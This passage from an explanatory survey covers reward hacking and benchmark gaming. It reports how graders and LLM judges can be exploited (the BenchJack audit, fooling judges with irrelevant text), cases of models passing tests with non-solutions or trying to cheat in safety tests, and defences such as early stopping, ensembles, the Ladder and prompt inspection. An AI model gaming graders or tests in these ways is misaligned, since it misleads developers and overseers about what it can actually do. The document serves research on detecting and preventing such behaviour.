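| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 8.96 | 9.55 |

The researchers assumed they had no access to the benchmarks' prompts, so keeping the prompts secret would not have prevented the attack. Checking the benchmarks on ordinary models would not have revealed the weakness either. No ordinary model produced text of this kind, so all three benchmarks ranked these models much as Chatbot Arena's voters did.

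These results are now mostly of historical interest. The judge was a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, and developers increasingly test models as agents that carry out tasks on a computer, usually with a program checking the result. Wang and colleagues audited ten popular agent benchmarks in 2026 and rated flaws that let an agent manipulate a judge as among the less serious, perhaps partly because few of these benchmarks rely on a judge.

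Grading programs had worse problems. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for ways to score highly on a benchmark without doing the tasks. It had to run each benchmark the official way and could use only the information and actions available to a model being tested. On nine of ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, it got near-perfect scores without solving any tasks.

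BenchJack reported 219 separate flaws, but a few basic design mistakes caused most of the damage because they exposed every task at once. Most often, the agent and the grader were not properly separated, or the grader trusted results that the agent could alter. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* summarizes an earlier audit that found shortcuts or impossible tasks in seven of ten agent benchmarks. Slides for *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* list a benchmark that an agent could pass by doing nothing, which can happen when the correct outcome of a task is to leave everything unchanged.

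Repairing flaws one at a time worked on only some of the benchmarks. A coding agent blocked almost all of the original exploits, but when BenchJack searched again, exploitability had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds of repairs, the share of exploitable tasks on those four was below 10 percent, and on two of them BenchJack found no more exploits, though some may remain. The other benchmarks had flaws in their underlying design, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

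The audit shows that anyone could have obtained high scores without ability, but not that any developer did. CAISI found that o4-mini passed the tests for five of 498 SWE-bench Verified problems with code that clearly would not have solved them. It found no such cases for the other four models. CAISI reports that successful cheating seemed relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, and that failed attempts were much more common. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may succeed more often. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in 2026 all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules.

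### Reading a suspicious score

A high score or a rapid rise is not suspicious by itself, because models have improved quickly and the test set-up can change scores a lot. On SWE-bench Pro, CAIS measured GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, at 37.4 percent with a simple command line and 52.1 percent with OpenAI's own coding tools. Testers should first compare models under the same set-up, then look for signs of gaming.

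| Pattern | Most likely explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes tests that require details missing from the description | It remembers or looked up the answers | Ask for the solution, giving only the problem's number |
| The score falls when testers block internet access and remove later versions of the code | It looked up the answers | Read the records of the problems it no longer solves |
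| A new model's rating slips as new votes arrive | The developer published the best of many versions | Calculate the rating from new votes only |
| A program that does nothing, or always gives the same answer, scores well | The grader is weak | Read the work that passed |
| Experts reject much of the work that passed | The grader is too lenient | Have experts review work from several models |

A lower score on newly written problems is harder to interpret, because the model may have memorized the old problems, the new ones may be harder, or the model may have been tuned to the old test.

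The size of the gain also helps narrow down the explanation. For a model that solves 80 percent of 500 problems, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so publishing the best of 27 equally good versions would add at most about 3.6 points on average. The gain would probably be smaller because versions of one model tend to fail on the same problems. This kind of luck cannot explain a 10-point jump on SWE-bench Verified, but leaked answers or a weak grader could.

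## Keeping a measure usable under optimization

Developers often have to use a measure they know will fail under enough optimization, because observing the goal directly is impractical. They can optimize less, make the measure harder to exploit, update it as it becomes less valid, restrict what people learn from it, or inspect what the optimization produced and remove the harmful parts. No single option makes all five assumptions behind trusting an optimized score hold, so most projects need several.

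### Limiting the pressure

The cheapest option is to stop early. Developers save copies of the policy during training, check them on an audit measure, and keep one from before the decline. The reinforcement-learning curve from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* shows how much a badly chosen stopping point costs. If training stops at *c* times the distance at which true quality peaks, the formula gives a share of the peak gain equal to

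$$c\,(1 - \ln c)$$

whatever the constants. Stopping at half the best distance keeps 85 percent of the gain, while going twice too far keeps 61 percent. At 2.7 times the best distance, nothing is left. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore stop on the early side.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the KL penalty and found that true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At any given distance, the penalty also raised the reward model's score without raising true quality, so the score overstated the real gain by more. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty does not guarantee any real gain.

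In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping rule that needs no audit during training. They studied small decision problems and, like Skalse and colleagues, treated the measure and the goal as directions in a space of behaviours. The rules of the environment confine policies to a region of this space with flat walls. Training first moves the policy straight in the measure's direction. When the policy reaches a wall, it continues along the wall in the direction that still raises the measure fastest. Each new wall can turn the path further from the measure's direction, so the path's angle to the goal's direction can eventually exceed 90 degrees.

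To find out how often this happens, the researchers generated grid worlds, random environments and branching trees. For each, they drew a true reward at random and built ten measures that ranged from closely matching it to being unrelated. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. That share depends on how the researchers generated the measures, so it does not predict how often a chatbot's training will go wrong.

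For the stopping rule, a developer must know that the goal's direction lies within some angle θ of the measure's. If the path now runs φ degrees from the measure's direction, the goal's direction could be as much as φ + θ degrees from the path. The goal cannot fall while that sum is below 90. The developer can work out φ from how fast the measure rises, so the rule is to stop when

$$\frac{\text{rise in the measure}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times \text{the rate in open space}$$

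where the rate in open space is the rate before the path reaches any wall. With θ at 30 degrees, training stops once the measure rises less than half as fast per unit of distance as it did at the start.

A safe stopping point gives up some real gain because the developer does not know which side of the measure the goal is on. Suppose θ is 30 degrees and the next wall turns the path 65 degrees from the measure's direction. The true reward would fall by 0.09 per unit of distance if the goal is on the far side, 95 degrees from the path, and rise by 0.82 if it is on the near side, 35 degrees from the path. The rule stops training in both cases. In the experiments it prevented every decline, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the true reward, depending on the environment. The losses were smaller when the measure was close to the goal.

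If a developer overestimates the angle θ, training only stops too soon, but underestimating it can remove the protection entirely. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the goal. The rule also requires an estimate of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, which is resource-intensive and noisy in large environments.

### Making the measure harder to exploit

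An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained for the same purpose. If three of them score an answer 4, 4 and 1, the average is 3, but a cautious developer can use the lowest score or subtract a penalty that grows with the disagreement. If each model overrates 5 percent of answers and their mistakes are independent, all three overrate the same answer once in 8,000 answers.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested these scoring rules in the gold-model set-up. Using best-of-*n* with *n* up to 12,500, the researchers saw no overoptimization with the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, but simple averaging led to overoptimization when they added 25 percent label noise. With reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

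Running several reward models multiplies the computation needed for scoring. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by giving one reward model three output layers, each producing its own score. With a reward model of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion, this approach reached about the same true quality as three separate models. It also needed only one pass through the training data, while the separate models had three passes.

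*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because all the members make some of the same errors. Ensembles did better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when only the later training differed. Errors can also come from shared training data. For example, if annotators overrated long answers, every reward model trained on their labels can learn to do the same, and then even the lowest score in the ensemble will be too high.

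Other methods keep a single measure and change what the policy maximizes. Laidlaw and colleagues used their guaranteed minimum for the true gain to derive a training method that lowers the reward by a multiple of the square root of the chi-squared divergence.

In April 2026 Liu and colleagues went further and trained against every goal that the measure could plausibly stand for. They count a reward as plausible if it has a chosen correlation *r* with the measure on the starting policy's behaviour. Training repeatedly finds the plausible reward on which the current policy does worst and improves the policy on that reward. A formula gives the worst reward directly, so no search is needed. They compared this method with the chi-squared penalty in the five settings that Laidlaw and colleagues had used. The table gives the average true reward, where higher is better and the units differ between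 rows.

| Setting | Starting policy | Chi-squared penalty | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic response | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

The older penalty did better in three of the five settings, but it had an advantage because its strength had been tuned on the true reward, which a developer would not have. In the chatbot setting, an ensemble reached a higher measured reward than the other two methods but a lower true reward, 16.12.

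Choosing *r* is the main difficulty. The paper reports results for nine values of *r* in each of the four settings other than the chatbot, and the trained policy beat the starting policy on true reward in only 13 of these 36 cases. Liu and colleagues suggest a moderate value, around 0.3 to 0.4, when nothing is known about the correlation. That worked for traffic and tomatoes, but it left the policy worse than at the start in the pandemic and blood-sugar settings. They also suggest estimating *r* from a sample with known true rewards and using the lower end of the confidence interval, which is safer.

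The guarantee gave no protection in these experiments. The worst case was negative in all 36 cases, while a policy that never changed would have a worst case of zero in the paper's standardized units. The improvements in the table are real, but the developer could not have been sure of them beforehand.

### Renewing the measure

As the policy's answers drift away from the reward model's training data, developers can collect the new answers, ask people to compare them, retrain the reward model on the results and continue training the policy. This addresses the assumption that the measure's errors stay small on the items that optimization reaches.

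Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their curve to predict the benefit. If a policy covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a fresh reward model each time, the final gain rises by

$$b\,d\,\ln k$$

where *b* is the constant that bends the curve down. With invented constants of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, a single round to the peak gains 1.8. Covering the same distance in two rounds gains 3.0, and in four rounds 4.3. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each further round adds less. The prediction assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round. It must also fail for large *k*, because the formula is wrong for very short distances. And since *a* does not change, retraining leaves the part of the gap that comes from plain noise untouched.

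*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold one, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimization never disappeared. Of the starting points compared for each round, the original policy was the most reliable, although it limited how far the policy could improve.

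These experiments used a judge that never tired and could not be fooled. New labels from human annotators correct the reward model only where the annotators notice a fault, and training can make faults harder to notice. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often end up with shared blind spots instead of removing them.

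Organizers can renew a benchmark by writing new questions and keeping them private, which makes it harder for the answers to enter training data. But anyone who tests a company's model over the internet still sends the questions to that company. Keeping questions private also doesn't stop a developer from testing many versions of a model and publishing only the luckiest result, or from fooling a judge with irrelevant text.

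Rotating the questions limits the damage from leaks. The organizers periodically replace some of them and publish the retired ones, so that outsiders can look for broken questions like those OpenAI's audits found. In private sets without such a schedule, broken questions can go unnoticed for years.

Newly written questions protect best against memorization, but they are expensive. The school mathematics problems that Zhang and colleagues commissioned cost about $150 each in annotator pay. Writing 500 such problems every three months would cost about $300,000 a year, and harder subjects would cost more. New questions also make scores harder to compare over time, because they may be harder or easier than the old ones. Organizers can estimate the difference by running several older models on both sets, as long as those models had not memorized the old set. If the format stays the same, developers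 can still raise scores by training models on that format.

### Protecting a test set that people must reuse

When nobody can afford new questions, the organizers can restrict what each submission reveals about the old ones. Many competitions round the scores or limit how often people can submit. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) calls such remedies poorly understood and proposes its own algorithm.

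1. Set a margin, for example one percentage point.
2. Score each new submission on the hidden test set.
3. If it beats the best released score by more than the margin, release its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. This becomes the new best.
4. Otherwise, show the old best score again and reveal nothing else.

A short run with a margin of one point looks like this.

| Submission | Score on the hidden test | Score needed | Score shown |
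|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.4 | none | 72 |
| 2 | 72.9 | above 73 | 72 |
| 3 | 73.6 | above 73 | 74 |
| 4 | 74.3 | above 75 | 74 |
| 5 | 71.0 | above 75 | 74 |
| 6 | 75.2 | above 75 | 75 |

The entrant cannot tell that submission 4 was better than submission 5. This hides a small real improvement, but also small improvements due to chance, which an entrant could otherwise collect and combine.

The Ladder would block the majority-vote attack that uses 1,000 random answer sheets on a test of 10,000 questions. Random sheets' scores have a standard error of half a point. If the first sheet scores 50.3, the leaderboard shows 50, and a later sheet must score above 51 to change it, which about one in 44 will do. The next change requires a score above 52, which about one sheet in 30,000 will reach. The attacker therefore learns the scores of about two sheets and cannot sort the rest, so the majority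 vote's score stays near 50 percent instead of reaching 60.

Blum and Hardt prove that their leaderboard algorithm keeps the best released score accurate even when people base each submission on earlier results. They also report that the algorithm withstood practical attacks and worked well on real submissions from a Kaggle competition. The guarantee covers only the best score, not every submission's score, so an earlier proof that a very similar task is impossible does not apply.

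Entrants can weaken the protection by opening more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a sufficient number of test items that grows roughly as

$$\frac{M}{\varepsilon^3}$$

where *M* is the number of accounts and ε the error that the organizer will accept. Leaving out constants and logarithms, an error of one percentage point takes about a million items with one account and ten million with ten. A test set that people use only once would need about 10,000. These are guarantees against the worst possible entrant, and ordinary entrants do much less damage.

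The *reusable holdout*, from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, applies the same idea to questions other than who is leading. The analyst has a training set but can query a separate holdout set only through an algorithm. When the analyst asks for a figure, such as a classifier's accuracy, the algorithm computes it on both sets. If the two results roughly agree, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing new about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added.

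For example, suppose the threshold is about 3 points. If a classifier has 81 percent accuracy in training and 80 percent on the holdout, the analyst receives the training figure, 81. If it has 90 percent in training and 79 percent on the holdout, the analyst receives a figure close to 79, which shows that the classifier has overfitted. Only answers of the second kind use up the holdout, so an analyst who rarely overfits can ask a very large number of questions. The analyst must accept some noise and never see the holdout directly.

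Both methods protect a score against repeated testing, but they don't help if the questions were in the training data or if the test measures the wrong thing.

### Reading what the optimization found

Reinforcement learning stores what a model learns in billions of numerical weights, where a developer cannot easily find an exploit. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) optimized the model's standing instructions instead of its weights. One language model attempts a batch of tasks, and a stronger one reads the attempts and their rewards, then rewrites the instructions. If the new instructions earn a higher reward on the same batch, they join a pool of candidates for further rewriting. The process produces about a page of ordinary text that a developer can read.

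They tested this on three tasks whose measures they had deliberately made exploitable. In one, the model had to connect two words through a chain of common phrases and then list every reason its phrases might be invalid. The grader also read this self-criticism, so admitting faults lowered the score. One set of optimized instructions included a rule never to "express doubt about your own answer".

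The researchers had a language model remove the instructions that caused the exploit and keep the rest. In all three tasks, this lowered the measured reward and raised the true reward. The table shows the results for the word chains.

| Instructions | True reward | Share of responses that used the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 0.39 | 47% |
| Edited by a model that knew the exploit | 0.49 | 25% |
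| Edited by a model told only to remove reward hacking | 0.41 | 43% |

The rise from 0.39 to 0.49 is only about 1.6 standard errors if the two sets of results are treated as independent. The evidence is somewhat stronger than this suggests, because the same instructions were tested before and after editing. The last row shows a more serious limitation, since a developer may not know the exploit in advance. But in the other two tasks, the general description worked about as well as the specific one.

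Exploits were much easier to spot in the instructions than in the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. Among word-chain models that often used the exploit, the instructions described it in 93 percent of cases, while the written reasoning almost never did. However, the researchers had asked the rewriting model to look for exploits. Without that request, the exploit was frequent in only one run, and that run's instructions described it about a third of the time.

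Instructions can be readable without making it clear why they change a model's behavior. In a task about users with delusional beliefs, instructions to use words like "Quantum" and "Surveillance" led the model to support the delusions, although no instruction told it to agree. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions fully matched the performance of reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll studied only simple exploits and used only one model to carry out the tasks.

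A developer who needs reinforcement learning can still optimize a prompt first, then revise the measure to remove any exploits this reveals before the main training run. The extra step adds relatively few model calls, since reinforcement learning took 20 to 160 times as many in these experiments.

### Matching the options to the assumptions

In the table, "limits" means the assumption may still be false but the optimization has less chance to exploit it. "Partly" means the option corrects only some of the errors. No option fully restores what the score leaves out. To do that, somebody has to notice what is missing and add it to the measure.

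| Option | Errors stay small on the items reached | Extreme scores reflect the goal | Raising the score raises the goal | Nobody adapts to the score | Nothing left out gets traded away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping or a KL penalty | limits | limits, if errors have light tails | limits | no | limits |
| Ensemble of reward models | partly, for errors not shared | partly, for errors not shared | no | no | no |
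| Chi-squared penalty or worst-case training | limits, if *r* is right | limits, if *r* is right | limits, if *r* is right | no | limits, if *r* is right |
| Retraining on the policy's new answers | yes, where judges see the fault | partly | partly | partly, until the next round | only if judges notice the loss |
| Private, rotating or new test questions | partly | yes, for luck on the old questions | partly, against memorization | partly, until the questions leak | no |
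| The Ladder or a reusable holdout | no | yes, for luck from repeated testing | no | partly, against probing of the test | no |
| Reading and editing optimized prompts | no | no | partly, for exploits that readers find | no | only if readers notice the loss |
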